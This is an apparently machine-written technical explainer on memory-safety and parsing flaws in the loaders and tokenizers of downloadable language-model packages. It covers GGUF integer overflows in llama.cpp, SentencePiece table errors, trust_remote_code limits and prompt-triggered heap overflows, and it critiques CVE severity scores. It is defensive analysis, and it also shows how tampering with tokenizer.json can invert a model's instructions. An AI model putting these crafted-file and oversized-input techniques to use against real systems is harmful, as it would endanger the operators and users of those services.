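# Parser vulnerabilities in the tokenizer and configuration files of machine-learning model packages

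## What a model package contains and which programs read it

A language model that people download and run themselves comes as a model package, a set of files containing the model's learned numbers (its weights), its settings and the data for its tokenizer. The tokenizer is the program that converts text into token IDs, the integers a model computes with, and the model's output back into text. Another program, the loader, reads the package and builds a usable model from it. Many packages come from the Hub, a public repository run by the company Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files.

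Loaders and tokenizers are parsers, programs that read data in an agreed format, and they fail in the ways that parsers for images, fonts and documents have failed for decades. The programmer assumes something about the input, such as that a stated length matches the real one, and someone supplies input that violates the assumption. The result may be a crash, corrupted memory, altered output or code execution, in which an attacker's instructions run with the program's permissions.

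Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, is a common way to load a package in research and development. llama.cpp is a C and C++ engine for running models on local hardware. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) lists Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that use it, so a defect in llama.cpp can also affect people who don't know they are using it.

### The files and their readers

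| File | Contents | Program that reads it | Language of that program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (safetensors, or the older pickle) | The learned numbers | safetensors library; PyTorch | Rust; Python and C++ |
| `config.json` | Architecture, number of layers, vocabulary size | Transformers | Python |
| `tokenizer.json` | Vocabulary, merge rules, processing steps | Hugging Face's tokenizers library | Rust |
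| `tokenizer_config.json` | Tokenizer class, special tokens, often a chat template | Transformers | Python |
| SentencePiece `.model` | Vocabulary, normalization rules, segmentation data | SentencePiece | C++ |
| `.py` files (optional) | Code for a kind of model that Transformers lacks | Transformers, through the Python interpreter | Python |
| `.gguf` | Weights, settings and tokenizer data in one file | llama.cpp | C++, with a separate reader in Python |

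The weights take up most of the space and have the simplest structure, a set of long, named arrays of numbers. Transformers splits very large models into several files and adds an index that maps each array to its file. The index is written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library loads safetensors files where they exist because the older format, Python's pickle, is insecure.

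`config.json` is short and readable. Its `model_type` value determines which of the several hundred classes listed in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* the loader instantiates, so a string in a downloaded file determines which part of the loader's own code runs. This is normal, and harmless as long as the string can only select from that list.

`tokenizer.json` holds the settings for every step of tokenization and the vocabulary, a table that pairs each token ID with its string. A Rust library usually reads the file. NVIDIA's *Tokenizer*, a manual page for its Dynamo serving system, describes a second, faster program that reads the same files. Dynamo falls back to the Hugging Face library when this program cannot load a file. Different installations may therefore use different parsers for the same `tokenizer.json`, and a patch to one parser does not fix the others.

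The companion file, `tokenizer_config.json`, specifies which tokenizer class Transformers should create. It can also declare special tokens, which mark structure, such as the start of a message, rather than represent ordinary text. Before Transformers version 5, many models had two tokenizers, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) reports that differences between them led to subtle bugs. Version 5 uses the Rust library by default and keeps Python and SentencePiece for models that need them.

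SentencePiece is a C++ tokenizer library from Google. Its `.model` file holds the tokenizer's data, not the language model's weights. The file contains the vocabulary, the segmentation data and all normalization rules, so that everyone who uses it gets the same tokens from the same text. The rules include a normalization table, which lists the Unicode characters that the tokenizer replaces before it splits the text, and their replacements.

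GGUF, llama.cpp's format, packs all this into a single binary file. According to the specification by ggml, the project behind the format, a file starts with a four-byte signature, a version number, a count of tensors (the arrays of weights) and a count of metadata entries. The metadata entries come next and include the list of token strings, a score and a type for each token, the merge rules, the IDs of the special tokens and the chat template. An optional entry holds a complete copy of `tokenizer.json`. Every string starts with its length as a 64-bit integer, every array starts with the type and number of its elements, and arrays may contain arrays. The weights come last, and the loader finds each tensor by its offset, the distance in bytes from the start of the weight data.

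This layout is quick to read and easy to extend, but it contains many numbers that the reading program has to check. A 64-bit length field in a file of a few kilobytes can hold a value of more than 18 quintillion. The specification requires the list of scores to be as long as the list of tokens, but it is just as easy to write a file that breaks this rule. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a post to a public mailing list, names two readers in the llama.cpp project that must make these checks, `gguf.cpp` in C++ and `gguf_reader.py` in Python.

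### From text to token IDs and back

Suppose someone types "Dény all unauthorized users", with a stray accent, into a program that uses the tokenizer from the uncased version of BERT, an older Google model. The sentence has 27 characters but takes up 28 bytes, because UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, uses two bytes for é. Unicode also allows the same letter to be written as a plain e followed by a combining accent, which looks identical on the screen but takes three bytes. A programmer who reserves memory by counting characters can get the size wrong for either spelling.

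Normalization comes first. BERT's normalizer lowercases the text and strips accents, which leaves "deny all unauthorized users". In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, "Héllò hôw are ü?" becomes "hello how are u?". Some tokenizers skip this stage, while others apply a normalization table from the package.

Next, the pre-tokenizer splits the text into word-like pieces. BERT's pre-tokenizer splits at spaces and punctuation, producing four words. Many newer tokenizers use a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings match, such as a run of letters with an optional space in front.

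Then each piece becomes one or more tokens. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes or characters and joins neighbouring pairs according to merge rules learned in training until no rule applies. BERT uses WordPiece, which takes the longest string in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. Each of the four words in this example is in the vocabulary as a single token, and their IDs are 9772, 2035, 24641 and 5198. A post-processor adds the special token 101 at the start and 102 at the end. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the same IDs for the sentence without the accent, because the two sentences are identical after normalization.

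To decode the IDs back into text, the tokenizer looks up the string for each one, leaves out the special tokens if the caller requests plain text, and joins the strings. The result is "deny all unauthorized users", without the original capital and accent, which decoding cannot restore.

GPT-2's tokenizer, which applies BPE to bytes, would return the sentence exactly as typed. It keeps spaces by marking them with a substitute symbol, and it reads é as two bytes, which may end up in one token or two, depending on the merge rules. Raschka points out that a token can hold just part of a character. A program that decodes tokens one at a time, such as a chat window that shows an answer as the model produces it, must therefore handle bytes that are not yet valid text.

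For chat models, a chat template first arranges the messages of a conversation and the special tokens between them into one string, which the tokenizer then processes. The template is a small program inside the package.

### Two untrusted inputs

Two groups of people can feed hostile data to these programs, and they have different victims.

The attacker is whoever controls the package. This can be the uploader, someone who has taken over the uploader's account, or someone who can write to the folder where the victim's machine keeps downloaded copies. The victim is the person or company that loads the package, on a developer's laptop or on a server that holds other people's data. The attacker chooses every byte in the package's files, including the lengths, counts and offsets, and often only needs the victim to try to open the model.

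An attack can also come through text sent to a model that the operator chose, perhaps from a publisher with a clean record. The attacker can be anyone able to send a prompt, and the victims are the operator of the service and its other users, who share the process that crashes or leaks. This attacker controls only a string, which is much less than a binary file, but may not need an account. Tokarev and Itach note that llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp, runs without authentication by default. The text doesn't have to come through a chat window either, since an application that summarises web pages passes text written by strangers to its tokenizer.

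llama.cpp's *Security Policy* draws the same line between "untrusted models" and "untrusted inputs". Under the second heading its maintainers write mostly about prompt injection, text that manipulates what a model does. The defects at issue in a tokenizer are of another kind. They strike ordinary code, often before the model has computed anything, and a model with perfect judgement would be no protection.

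The publisher's vocabulary, normalization table and regular expression determine how the tokenizer treats a user's text, so a file may load normally and cause problems only when the tokenizer processes certain prompts.

### Kinds of defect

Memory errors occur mostly in C and C++ programs. A running program keeps data in two main areas, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of the functions currently running; each call adds a layer and each return removes one. Its size is limited, so a function that calls itself too many times uses it up and crashes the program. The heap is a larger pool from which the program requests blocks of whatever size it needs, and it usually holds vocabularies and text buffers. In C and C++, the programmer is largely responsible for requesting enough memory, staying within the block and releasing it at the right time.

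An out-of-bounds read or write is access to memory outside the block that the program reserved. A read can crash the program or disclose data next to the block, such as part of another user's conversation. A write does more harm because it changes data that belongs to another part of the program. Programmers call an out-of-bounds write on the heap a heap overflow, and an attacker who controls the written data can sometimes use it to execute code. Bad arithmetic is a common cause. If a program multiplies a count from a file by the size of one element and the product does not fit in the integer type, the value wraps around to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves a small block and writes more data than the block can hold.

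A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a block of memory and later uses its old address. By then the allocator may have reassigned that memory, possibly to a buffer containing an attacker's text. Servers are prone to this bug because one thread can free an object while another is still using it.

Rust rules out most of these errors in ordinary code. When an index falls outside an array, a Rust program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way. In a server, a panic may still amount to denial of service, which means making a program crash, hang, or run out of memory or time. Regular expressions can also cause denial of service in any programming language, a problem called ReDoS (regular-expression denial of service). Some matching engines try one way of fitting the pattern after another, and for certain patterns the number of attempts grows very quickly as the text gets longer.

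Deserialization rebuilds objects in memory from stored bytes. It becomes dangerous when those bytes can name functions to call. Pickle allows this, so loading a malicious pickle file may be enough to run the attacker's code, even without a memory error.

Public records of such defects carry a CVE number, an identifier that lets advisories, patches and scanners refer to the same flaw. Most also carry a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, calculated from ratings of whether an attack works over a network, whether a victim must do something first, and how much damage results. The scores are less exact than they look, because these ratings can be disputed. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers an integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. It gives a score of 8.9 and rates the attack as working over a network without any action by the victim,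 though somebody has to load the file. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) covers a heap overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer that is triggered by input text. It gives a score of 8.6 and rates the attack as local and dependent on a user's action, though on a server the text can come from a stranger. One could argue for the opposite ratings in both cases. Scores also depend on the version of CVSS. Tokarev and Itach report two use-after-free flaws in llama-server that each score 9.2 under version 4.0 and 8.1 under version 3.1.

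### What `trust_remote_code=False` promises

Some packages contain Python files because they use an architecture that Transformers does not yet include. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is False by default, controls whether that code may run. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that with True the library "will execute code present on the Hub on your local machine", and advises using it only for repositories whose code the user has read. With False, Transformers may still read the package's data, but it is not supposed to run Python code from the repository.

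The promise covers only whether code runs, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, reported that Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 could save a Python file from a repository to the user's disk before checking for consent (CVE-2026-80047). Hugging Face corrected the order in version 5.17.0 but disputed the flaw's severity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had scored it 7.8, as if an attacker gained full control. Hugging Face scored it 4.3, because the file never ran if the user declined. Hugging Face's argument is the stronger one on execution, which is what the setting controls. But according to Rapid7, the promise failed outright in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models, where versions before 0.38.0 could run a stranger's code with the setting at False.

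Even when the promise holds, it covers only Python code from the repository, not the correctness of the C++ or Rust code that parses the rest of the package. Safe weight formats have the same limit. A safetensors file holds numbers and descriptions of arrays and cannot name a function to call, which prevents the kind of attack that pickle allows. But the loader still opens the other files. `config.json` may hold a value that causes a carelessly written loader to fetch code from somewhere else, and the chat template is itself a program. The GGUF overflow in CVE-2025-53630 required only numbers that the reader failed to check, not code in the file.

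An attacker also doesn't need a software defect to change what a model does. Training determines how the weights process each token ID, but the mapping from words to IDs is stored in a plain-text file that can be edited. NVIDIA's example changes one line of `tokenizer.json` so that "deny" receives 3499, the ID of "allow". The publisher's weights are unchanged, but the model processes an order to deny all unauthorized users as an order to allow them.

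## Memory errors when C and C++ loaders read metadata and vocabularies

When llama.cpp loads a GGUF file, it must rely on the file itself for the size of data it has not read yet. It reads an element count, calculates how many bytes those elements need, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies the elements into it. A malicious file can make it reserve too little memory or copy too much data.

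Talos' *CVE-2024-21825*, a report by Cisco's security research group, reproduces the code of an early GGUF reader. It worked in this order:

1. It read the header, including the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. It reserved one block with room for a record of every metadata entry.
3. For each entry, it read the name and a number that stood for the type of the value.
4. If the value was an array, it read the type of the elements and their count.
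5. If the elements were strings, as in a vocabulary, it reserved 16 bytes for each, enough for the string's length and the address of its text. It then read strings until it reached the count.

Every number in this procedure came from the file, except the sizes of the program's own records. The loader later builds the vocabulary from the arrays, giving token ID 0 the first string and the first score, token ID 1 the second of each, and so on. This later code is usually written on the assumption that the code that read the file has already checked everything.

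Much of the evidence for the defects comes from AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that puts forbidden zones around heap blocks and stops the program when it touches one. A report from this tool proves that the program accessed memory outside a block, but not that a normal build would crash, and it is far from proof that an attacker could execute code. To execute code, an attacker usually needs a stray write to hit something the program will act on later, such as a function's address. The attacker also needs to know which address to put there, and modern operating systems randomise addresses to prevent this. A model file can help the attacker hit the right target, because the sizes of its strings and arrays influence how the heap is arranged. It helps much less with finding the right address, because a file cannot adapt to the addresses on a particular machine.

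### Sizes that wrap round

The early reader multiplied the number of strings by 16, the size of one record in bytes, without checking that the result fitted into a 64-bit integer. Suppose instead that integers had only eight bits and couldn't hold more than 255. If a file gave a count of 17 strings, they would need 17 × 16 = 272 bytes, but an 8-bit integer starts again from 0 after 255, so the program would calculate 272 − 256 = 16. It would reserve 16 bytes, enough for one record, and then try to write 17 records, all but one of them outside the block.

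Talos confirmed the heap overflow by running the real reader under AddressSanitizer, which caught an eight-byte write immediately after a 192-byte block with room for 12 records. Talos also scores the flaw 8.8 and states that a crafted file can lead to code execution, but its report does not demonstrate code execution. Half of each record is an address that the memory allocator picked, so an attacker would have had less control over the data written past the block than if the program had copied bytes straight from the file.

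Talos contacted the llama.cpp project on 29 January 2024, and the project released a patch the same day. The data company Databricks had found the flaw independently at about the same time, which suggests it was not hard to find. The same function also multiplied the number of metadata entries by the size of a record, again without a check in the published code.

The usual way to prevent overflow in a multiplication is to divide the maximum value by one factor first and check the other factor against the result. On the 8-bit computer, 255 divided by 16 is 15 with a remainder, so the program can reject any count above 15 before multiplying. According to the oss-security post of May 2026, the newer reader in `gguf.cpp` checks the numbers of tensors and metadata entries this way.

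Sums can wrap round too, and they are easier to overlook because each number in them may be perfectly reasonable. A program that wants to hold several tensors in one block has to add up their sizes. With three invented tensors and 8-bit integers, the addition goes like this:

| Tensor | Size in bytes | True total | Total in an 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 90 | 190 | 190 |
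| Third | 80 | 270 | 14 |

The loader reserves 14 bytes for 270 bytes of data. A limit of 100 bytes per tensor would not have prevented this. Before each addition, the loader has to check how many more bytes it can add before the integer wraps. After the second tensor it can add 65, but the third needs 80, so the loader should reject the file.

CVE-2025-53630, published in July 2025, is an integer overflow in `gguf_init_from_file_impl`, the central function of the newer GGUF reader. OSV's entry describes the result as an out-of-bounds read or write on the heap and identifies the commit that fixed it, but not which calculation overflowed. Nobody recorded when the bug was introduced, so OSV marks every build before the fix as affected. The severity score includes the rating "proof of concept", which means that demonstration code was available but the scorers knew of no attacks. The entry does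 not describe what that code did, so it is evidence of a memory error but does not establish whether an attacker could execute code.

The fix for CVE-2025-53630 was incomplete. Intruder, a security company, describes CVE-2026-27940 as another integer overflow in the same function, and as a bypass of the earlier bug because the fix "overlooked some areas". The reader again reserves too small a block on the heap, then calls `fread`, the C library function that copies data from a file into memory, which writes at least 528 bytes past the end of the block. llama.cpp fixed this second defect in build b8146, some 2,300 build numbers after the last one that OSV lists as affected by the first. Users of the builds in between were still exposed to the second overflow.

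The public description does not identify the remaining calculation, but such a bypass can arise when a program adds to a total it has already checked. Suppose that the repaired program on the 8-bit computer checks every tensor it adds and reaches a valid total of 250 bytes, then elsewhere adds 10 bytes for its own bookkeeping. The result, 260, wraps to 4, so the block is far too small even though every check on the tensors worked. A repair therefore has to cover all the arithmetic between reading the file and requesting memory, including steps that involve only the program's own constants.

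Of the GGUF defects with public records, CVE-2026-27940 looks the most useful to an attacker, because hundreds of the overflowing bytes come directly from the file. Intruder's entry describes an overflow but not a working takeover. The only hint of possible code execution is the score of 7.8, which assumes a severe effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. That score rates the attack as local and dependent on a user's action, whereas CVE-2025-53630, in the same function, is rated as remote and needing no user action.

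The oss-security post reports six further problems in the two GGUF readers. The one it rates critical is an integer overflow that can cause out-of-bounds reads on 32-bit systems. These claims warrant caution because they come from a single unnamed poster, who dated the discovery and the publication to the same day, and the post includes no response from llama.cpp's maintainers. Several of the problems also depend on a 32-bit system, which few people use to run language models.

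The C++ reader rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, but the poster found no such limit in the Python reader, where a very large dimension count could make the program try to read about 32 gigabytes. Tools that convert and inspect GGUF files use the Python reader, so someone who opens a suspicious file with one of them before loading it may be relying on the parser with fewer checks.

### Elements of the wrong type

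A GGUF reader can still get the size of an array wrong when it has the correct element count, because the size also depends on the element type. Token scores are normally four-byte floating-point numbers. If a file declares them as one-byte elements, the reader correctly reserves one byte per token, but code that later treats the array as four-byte numbers will read four times as much. With a vocabulary of eight tokens, for example, it would read 32 bytes from an eight-byte block.

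In C and C++, a programmer can cause this kind of error with a single cast, an instruction to treat data as a certain type without converting or checking it. A loader can prevent the error by comparing the type declared in the file with the type the code expects, and rejecting the file if they differ.

In April 2026, VincHmann's *gguf-security-poc* reported an out-of-bounds read in llama.cpp's vocabulary loading. AddressSanitizer detected it in a build that was current at the time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the read can extend up to 96 kilobytes past the end of the memory block. The report does not claim code execution, and there is no obvious route to it, since the program only reads the out-of-bounds memory.

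VincHmann asserts that a normal build carries on with the wrong scores and silently splits text differently. This is plausible, because this kind of tokenizer uses the scores to choose how to split a word, and almost any four bytes can be read as a number. Of 32,000 scores, the first 8,000 would each combine four bytes from the file, and the rest would come from memory next to the array. Two machines could then tokenize the same sentence differently. This achieves little as an attack, because anyone who can change the declared type of the scores can also change the scores themselves, with a predictable result and no memory error.

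The oss-security post describes a related weakness one step earlier, where the C++ reader accepts the type number from the file without checking that it stands for a known type. The poster rates this weakness as medium and thinks it could cause a division by zero, which would stop the program.

### A token string of more than two gigabytes

CVE-2025-49847 concerns the llama.cpp function that turns a token ID back into text. The caller supplies a buffer and states its capacity. If the token's string fits, the function copies it and returns the number of bytes copied. If it doesn't fit, the function returns the required size as a negative number, so that the caller can try again with a larger buffer. This convention requires signed integers, and llama.cpp uses 32-bit ones, but the string's length is a 64-bit unsigned integer.

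The function converted the string's length to the smaller type before comparing the two numbers. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so a length one byte greater becomes −2,147,483,648. On the imaginary 8-bit computer, signed integers run from −128 to 127, so a length of 200 becomes −56. If the buffer has room for 10 bytes, the function checks whether 10 is less than −56. It isn't, so the function copies the string using the original length and writes 200 bytes into the 10-byte buffer.

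llama.cpp (2025) described the flaw in a security advisory, and NVD's *CVE-2025-49847 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives b5662 as the first fixed build. The advisory lists several operations that convert tokens to text and so reach the faulty function, among them decoding, sampling (the choice of the next token) and grammar checks, which restrict the model's output to a required format. Loading the model is also on the list, so the victim doesn't need to type a prompt. A similar mix-up of signed and unsigned numbers caused CVE-2025-52566, in which the dangerous length comes from prompt text.

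The advisory recommends comparing both numbers as unsigned values. On the 8-bit computer, the function would then find that 10 is less than 200 and would not copy the token. But the advisory's fix still computes the error value with the old conversion. A length of 200 would become −56, and the function would negate it and return 56, which a caller would treat as a successful copy of 56 bytes. It is safer to reject tokens this long before any conversion.

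The oss-security post quotes a constant in `gguf.cpp` that limits strings to 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). Triggering CVE-2025-49847 requires a token of at least 2,147,483,648 bytes, twice that limit. If the reader applies the limit to every string, a GGUF file cannot trigger the flaw, even if the comparison is still wrong. The poster assumes the limit is in force and objects only that it is too high, because strings of that size can exhaust a computer's memory. The post proposes 64 megabytes instead, which would also be low enough to block this attack.

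The advisory reports that llama.cpp crashes as soon as it loads the oversized token. It also claims, without demonstrating it, that an attacker could take over the program by overwriting return addresses or the allocator's records. The size of the overflow makes a takeover less likely. Copying two gigabytes into a small buffer will usually run into memory that the operating system has not assigned to the program, and the system then stops the program before it can act on the corrupted data. The size of the file would not arouse suspicion, since many ordinary models are far larger than two gigabytes.

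### A default ID beyond the end of the vocabulary

A file can also be internally consistent but conflict with a value built into the loader. llama.cpp's *Heap-based Buffer Over-read in llama_model_load* (2025), an advisory without a CVE number, describes a file whose vocabulary had only one entry. Many models have a special token that marks the beginning of a text, and llama.cpp assumes by default that its ID is 1. Because IDs start at 0, a vocabulary needs at least two entries for this token to exist.

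While reading the vocabulary, the loader warned about a missing newline token and a possibly incorrect tokenizer configuration, but it did not reject the file. A function that prints a summary of the model then looked up the text of token 1. The vocabulary had only one entry, so the function read past the end of the list and crashed the program. AddressSanitizer located the read at the first byte after the 40-byte block that held the entry. Comparing every special-token ID with the size of the vocabulary before using it would prevent this error, whether the ID comes from the file or from the program's defaults.

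The advisory's claims match its evidence, which is rare. It shows a crash, gives denial of service as the only impact, and rates the severity as moderate. It is less helpful to users checking whether they are safe, because it lists the same commit as both the affected and the patched version.

The program output in the advisory also shows llama.cpp reporting more than four million trillion parameters and a total size of 0.00 MiB, a discrepancy the advisory does not comment on. At four bytes per parameter, the true total is just too large for a 64-bit integer, so the calculated size had evidently wrapped round to zero. The loader accepted a model of impossible size, printed its dimensions and continued until it failed on a missing token. The advisory appeared two weeks before the record of CVE-2025-53630.

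### Normalization tables

SentencePiece's `.model` files contain a normalization table, which is more complex than a list of strings. In the readable form described in SentencePiece's documentation, each line pairs a sequence of Unicode characters with a replacement. For example, one line replaces a capital A, a combining circumflex and a combining grave accent with the single character Ầ. If several rules match at the same place, SentencePiece applies the longest match. People who train a tokenizer can use a standard set of rules or write their own, and the training program compiles the rules into the model file.

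The compiled table starts with the length of a search tree, followed by the tree itself and then the replacement strings. The tree is a trie, in which each step consumes one byte of the input and sequences with the same beginning share their first steps. SentencePiece packs it into a flat array of integers, which a program can search directly without building anything first. Unity's *PrecompiledNormalizer*, a manual page for the game engine's AI library, describes the strings as null-terminated, meaning each ends with a zero byte.

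To normalize text, the program follows the text's bytes through the trie and keeps the longest match. According to a comment in Android's C++ reader for these tables, a match returns an offset into the block of strings. Suppose a table has two rules, which replace é with e and ü with u. Its string block is the four bytes e, zero, u, zero. The two bytes of é lead through the trie to offset 0, and the two bytes of ü lead to offset 2. The program then copies bytes from the matched offset until it finds a zero.

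A crafted table can break this procedure in several places. The stated length of the trie may exceed the length of the table, or an offset may point outside the string block. If the final zero is missing, a program that searches for it without a limit reads into neighbouring memory until it finds another zero. Android's reader checks that the offset is inside the block, and a Rust reader of the same tables, in docs.rs' *spm_precompiled 0.1.4*, also stops searching at the end of the data.

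SentencePiece had a memory error of this kind in versions before 0.2.1. The CVE Program's *Invalid Memory Access in Sentencepiece* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-1260, consists of one sentence, in which Google says that the error occurs with a model file "not created in the normal training procedure". Such a defect can survive for years partly because SentencePiece's own training program does not produce a file that triggers it, so ordinary use and tests never reveal it.

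The public accounts differ on which code was at fault. SentencePiece's release notes for 0.2.1 mention a heap overflow with "an invalid precompiled normalization model", which points to the table. Aikido's *sentencepiece is vulnerable to Heap-based Buffer Overflow* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, places the error in a component called PrefixMatcher, which builds its own trie from a list of strings at runtime.

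A C++ string view stores an address and a length, so it doesn't need a zero byte at the end. A traditional C string is represented by an address alone and ends at the next zero byte. According to Aikido, PrefixMatcher passed only the addresses from string views to a function that expected C strings. If no zero byte followed a string, the function read past the end of the heap block.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) links the CVE to a specific commit. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-1260* (2026), a blog post, prints what it says are the key lines of that commit. In them, the new code passes the string lengths along with the addresses, so the trie builder no longer has to look for terminating zeros. This change would fix the error that Aikido describes, but it fits less well with the release notes, because PrefixMatcher's trie and the precompiled table are separate structures. Version 0.2.1 may have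 fixed two errors, or the release notes may describe one error loosely. Google's record does not settle the question, so the missing terminator is a probable but unconfirmed cause.

None of these accounts demonstrates code execution. Red Hat, which ships SentencePiece in its AI products, lists denial of service, information disclosure and "potentially arbitrary code execution" in *CVE-2026-1260*. Aikido also warns of memory corruption, but it describes a read past the end of a block, which corrupts memory only if the program then copies the overlong string into a space that is too small. Aikido does not show such a copy. Google still scored the flaw 8.5 under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab and Red Hat give it 7.8 under CVSS 3.1. CISA recorded no known exploitation when the CVE appeared on 22 January 2026.

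By then the fix was at least five months old. Aikido had listed version 0.2.1 as the fixed version on 18 August 2025 and labelled its entry "Pre-CVE". Anyone who relied on CVE numbers to decide what to update had no reason to replace the older library until January.

Some larger products also include the library. Red Hat released corrected versions of its OpenShift AI platform, but in July 2026 its part of the CVE record still listed the Nvidia and AMD editions of its AI Inference Server as affected. Red Hat says its products are at risk only if they process untrusted model files.

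SentencePiece has needed further repairs since. *osv-2026-646* (2026), an entry in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, records an eight-byte read past the end of a heap block in the function that splits text into tokens. The error was found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds altered inputs to open-source programs until they fail, and SentencePiece's developers have fixed it. The entry does not indicate whether the model file or the input text caused the failure.

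## Prompt text that corrupts memory or crashes the inference engine

Even if an operator loads models only from trusted publishers, the tokenizer still has to process whatever text users send. Text alone has crashed inference engines, the programs that run models, and in llama.cpp it has also corrupted memory. The text an attacker has to send ranges from a few dozen characters to about two gigabytes.

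### More than two billion tokens

A program that calls llama.cpp's tokenizer can't know in advance how many token IDs a text will produce, so it doesn't know how much memory to reserve. llama.cpp gets around this by tokenizing twice:

1. The caller runs the tokenizer with no buffer, or with one that may be too small.
2. The tokenizer builds the full list of IDs in its own memory. If the list doesn't fit into the caller's buffer, it returns the length as a negative number.
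3. The caller reserves a buffer of that length and runs the tokenizer again, which now copies the IDs into it.

CVE-2025-52566 closely resembles CVE-2025-49847, the flaw in the function that turns IDs back into text. In both, the code converted an unsigned length to a signed 32-bit integer before comparing it with the buffer's capacity. In CVE-2025-52566, the shortest list that triggered the flaw had 2,147,483,648 tokens, which the conversion turned into a length of −2,147,483,648. No capacity is lower than that, so the list appeared to fit into any buffer. The code then used the original length to copy the list, which at four bytes per ID came to 8,589,934,592 bytes.

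llama.cpp's advisory gives a formula for how much of this lands outside the buffer: the number of tokens minus 2,147,483,648, times four. That can't be right, because it gives zero for exactly the number of tokens that triggers the flaw. The code writes every token, so the overflow is the number of tokens written minus the buffer's capacity, times four bytes.

The capacity depends on the caller, and the advisory shows code from two callers. The command-line chat program llama-run makes its first pass with no buffer and a capacity of zero. `common_tokenize`, a helper function that llama-server and other programs use, starts with room for one token per byte of text, plus two more if the tokenizer is set to add special tokens. The second column of figures below assumes a text of two billion bytes that somehow produces more tokens than it has bytes.

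| | llama-run, first pass | `common_tokenize` |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced | 2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Length after conversion | −2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| Buffer capacity in tokens | 0 | 2,000,000,002 |
| Tokens outside the buffer | 2,147,483,648 | 147,483,646 |
| Bytes outside the buffer | 8,589,934,592 | 589,934,584 |
| Bytes by the advisory's formula | 0 | 0 |

In llama-run, the result should only be a crash. Without a buffer, the first write goes to address zero, which operating systems leave unassigned so that such mistakes stop the program. However, the advisory, which used llama-run for its demonstration, reports that a debugger showed the destination on the heap. This is hard to reconcile with the code it includes.

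The advisory also doesn't cover the length of the text, which reaches the tokenizer as a signed 32-bit integer too. A text of 2,147,483,648 bytes would arrive with a negative length, and building a C++ string from it would fail. The tokenizer can therefore read at most 2,147,483,647 bytes, but triggering the bug takes at least one token more than that. The text has to yield about one token per byte, whereas ordinary English has several bytes per token. The remaining tokens have to come from another source, such as a start token that the tokenizer adds or a normalization table that replaces one character with several.

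The condition is stricter still for `common_tokenize`, where a heap overflow requires a tokenizer that produces more tokens than the initial buffer size. A comment in the code calls that size an "upper limit for the number of tokens". If the limit always held, this caller would be safe, because either the limit fits into a signed 32-bit integer and so does the number of tokens, or it doesn't fit and the program fails while trying to reserve the buffer.

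Two other parts of llama.cpp interfered with the demonstration. The older chat-template code reserves 1.25 bytes for every byte of the messages, and with a message this long it stopped with an error saying that the array was too large. A 64-bit computer allows arrays far larger than the 2.7 gigabytes needed, so the calculated size had probably overflowed to a negative number. The error stopped the program before it reached the integer overflow being demonstrated. The newer Jinja code has no such step. With byte-pair encoding, recursion in the regular-expression code exhausted the stack before any copying began. The demonstration therefore used a Unigram tokenizer, the kind in Google's older T5 models, although most current chat models use byte-pair encoding.

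### Is that worth 8.6?

The score of 8.6 in OSV's entry includes a rating of low attack complexity, which is odd for an attack that needs an unusual two-gigabyte prompt. Sending the prompt over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take almost three minutes. The prompt, a copy of it and the list of IDs take up about 13 gigabytes of memory in llama-run. In `common_tokenize`, the buffer raises this to about 21 gigabytes, also without counting the model. Computers that run language models often have that much memory, so the memory requirement alone doesn't rule out the attack, but a web server or proxy that limits the size of requests would block it.

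Limiting the model's context, the number of tokens it can take in at once, doesn't help, because the program has to tokenize the text before counting the tokens.

The score is also based on the assumptions that confidentiality and integrity are completely lost and that damage spreads beyond the vulnerable program. Without the assumption that damage spreads, the score would be 7.8. The advisory claims "potential" code execution and describes in general terms what an attacker might overwrite, but it doesn't demonstrate a takeover. The function can write only token IDs, which are all smaller than the vocabulary size. A 64-bit address takes up the space of two IDs, and most addresses don't split into two numbers that small, so an attacker would have little choice over what to write.

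The score of 8.6 looks too high, because the evidence supports a crash under unusual conditions and a heap overflow under even more unusual ones. NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail* (2025) gives no score of its own.

llama.cpp fixed the flaw in build b5721. llama.cpp's *vocab : prevent tokenizer overflow*, the change in question, checks the length while it is still an unsigned 64-bit number. If the list has 2,147,483,647 tokens or more, the function logs an error and returns −2,147,483,648 without copying anything. The choice of number matters because callers read any other negative result as a required buffer size. This one can't be a required size, since its positive counterpart doesn't fit into the type. According to the commit's notes, an earlier draft aborted the program instead, which would have replaced memory corruption with an easy denial of service.

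Callers have to handle the new value. The commit changed `common_tokenize` to raise an error when it receives this value, but did not change llama-run, which still negates the result to get a buffer size. In practice, negating −2,147,483,648 in a 32-bit integer gives the same negative number, and the attempt to reserve a buffer of that size fails. A huge prompt would therefore probably still stop llama-run, but without writing outside a buffer.

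### A vocabulary that disappears during a request

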